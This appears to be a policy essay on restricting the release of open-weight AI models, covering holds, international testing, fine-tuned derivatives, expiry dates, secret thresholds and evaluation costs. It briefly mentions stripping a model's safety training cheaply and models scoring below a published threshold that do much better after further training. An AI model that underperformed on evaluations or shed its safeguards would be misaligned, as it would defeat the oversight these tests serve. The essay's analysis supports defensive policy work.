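Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ is the length of the restriction in years. If defenders and attackers each take three months on average, μ and λ are both 4 per year, and a three-month restriction has a 43 percent chance of success. Doubling its length raises this only to 49 percent, and even a permanent restriction could not exceed 50 percent. If defenders finish twice as fast, a three-month restriction has a 63 percent chance of success. Money for patching would therefore achieve more than extending the restriction by three months.

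Commey warns that the lag between model releases differs from the time attackers need. A state agency might steal the weights or copy a closed model's abilities through distillation well before an open rival appears, while a small hospital waits for a model it can afford and run. Suppose the agency needs two months on average and the hospital a year. After three months without a release, the agency has a 22 percent chance of still lacking an equivalent, and the hospital a 78 percent chance. Restricted access should therefore include small defenders, or organisations that can protect them. But unskilled attackers are also slow to find substitutes, and a hold does the most to stop them.

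### Developers outside the regime

A rival in a country outside the regime could publish a model like Heron in June without any tests, and the American restriction would immediately lose its purpose. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish regardless of what others do. Chip controls may slow the training of later models, but, as Commey points out, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

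International testing is the best reply. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that AI safety institutes use their existing network to agree on common evaluation methods, although their priorities differ. It cites a precedent from chemical weapons control, where a scientific advisory board regularly assesses technical advances that could affect the treaty. Each country could test its own developers' AI models by a shared procedure and exchange the results without sending unpublished weights abroad.

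Governments might suspect each other of reporting false results. This is less of a problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can run the same tests once the weights are published. A country that hid a dangerous result would probably be caught within weeks. That would be too late to stop that model's release, but other governments would be less likely to accept the country's next report.

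Some common ground already exists. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The resulting safeguards were weak, but a combined regime would require the same order. Biology, where Amodei thinks China has its own reasons to cooperate, is the most promising place to start.

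Governments can also get advance warning without foreign cooperation. NTIA recommended testing closed models stronger than the available open ones to predict what open models will soon be able to do. If a closed model can break into hospital networks in March, hospitals should prepare for an open model with the same ability by late summer.

None of this stops a developer that refuses to take part and has its government's support. No release regime handles this case well. Other governments can only include the foreign model in the baseline, lift domestic restrictions that no longer prevent anything, and spend more on defences.

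### Modified versions of a cleared model

Heron's clearance does not cover models that other people make from it. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to its derivatives, which people can fine-tune, merge with other models, connect to new tools and republish. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

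Testers can address much of this by creating and evaluating the derivatives before anyone else does. If the reviewer bases Heron's clearance on its most dangerous fine-tuned copy, an attacker who only removes the refusals gets nothing beyond what the reviewer has already considered. The decision should list the testers' assumptions so that outsiders can see when new methods have made the decision outdated.

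The developer's own changes are easier to control. Tse and colleagues want the developer to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tool use or form of release. A new version of Heron would therefore need its own review, and so would an old hosted version if the developer decided to publish its weights.

Hosting sites are the most practical place to act on versions that other people make. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face has 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone. Fully evaluating them at $100,000 each would cost about $15 billion, while automatic checks at $100 each would cost about $15 million. Sites could look for models that comply with dangerous requests or were trained on dangerous data, and examine those more closely. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying the original model behind a derivative,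 though a determined person can defeat these methods.

Hosting sites can make dangerous versions harder to find, but people can still exchange them privately. A reviewer also cannot fully guard against a fine-tuning method that somebody invents two years after the release, because the reviewer cannot know how large a safety margin to leave.

### Temporary limits that never end

AI Frontiers argues that caution keeps open models permanently behind closed ones, and notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. A series of short holds could have the same effect even if each one looked reasonable. Companies also have a reason to prolong the holds. Commey observes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it improves security.

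An expiry date like Heron's makes sense when defenders can catch up. An outside reviewer should decide on any extension, so that the developer cannot present a business preference as a safety measure.

Expiry dates also have to bind the reviewer, or a slow evaluation will delay a release without anyone having decided to delay it. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified a problem with deadlines in a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI. A developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

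What happens after a missed deadline should depend on whether the release is reversible. If CAISI ran late, Heron's developer could open the hosted service, which it could still withdraw, but would have to hold back the weights for one extension of, say, 30 days. After that, the government could prevent publication only by showing a judge some evidence of danger. This would give CAISI a strong reason to hire enough testers.

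The reply is weaker for dangers that defenders cannot fix quickly. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may eventually become too capable for any safe form of open release. Letting such a restriction expire on a fixed date would be reckless, but without a date it may last forever. Publishing the conditions for release and reviewing them regularly would make the restriction easier to challenge, but would not guarantee that it ends.

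### Secret thresholds without appeal

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a developer can decline to give the US government early access to a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The NSA's threshold for hacking ability is secret. That secrecy is tolerable in a voluntary programme, but if the same threshold could block publication, a developer might lose years of work because of a test it had never seen and could not contest.

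This problem has a fairly complete answer. The government can keep the test questions secret while publishing the kinds of ability it measures, the level that triggers review and the consequences of reaching that level. It can give the developer its own results and a written explanation. Where details are too dangerous to disclose, an independent expert with a security clearance can examine them and advise the judge who hears the appeal.

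American law may require something similar. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A government that wants its restrictions to survive in court would therefore be wise to include the protections that the judges in *Bernstein* found missing.

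Publishing the threshold makes it easier for developers to aim just below it. Keeping the test questions secret limits this, and so does testing fine-tuned copies, since a model that underperforms on the original test may do much better after further training.

### Costs that only large firms can bear

Training Heron would cost about $97 million if an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at the speed the European Commission assumes. A $1 million evaluation would add about 1 percent. The small biology model would cost about $200,000 to train, so a $100,000 evaluation would add about 50 percent. A requirement that a large company could easily afford could therefore end a university project.

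Exempting small developers would solve the cost problem but let the most worrying small models through. It would be better for governments to provide the cheap first check for free and pay for full evaluations of the few small models it flags, while large developers cover their own costs. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

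A hold also imposes a second burden that is harder to share. Heron's developer can sell online access while it waits, but a university that planned only to publish weights has no service or customers. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that restricted access requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. A public computing centre could host the model for approved users during the hold so that research could continue. This would not help a start-up whose customers need the weights on their own machines, and which could run out of money before the review.
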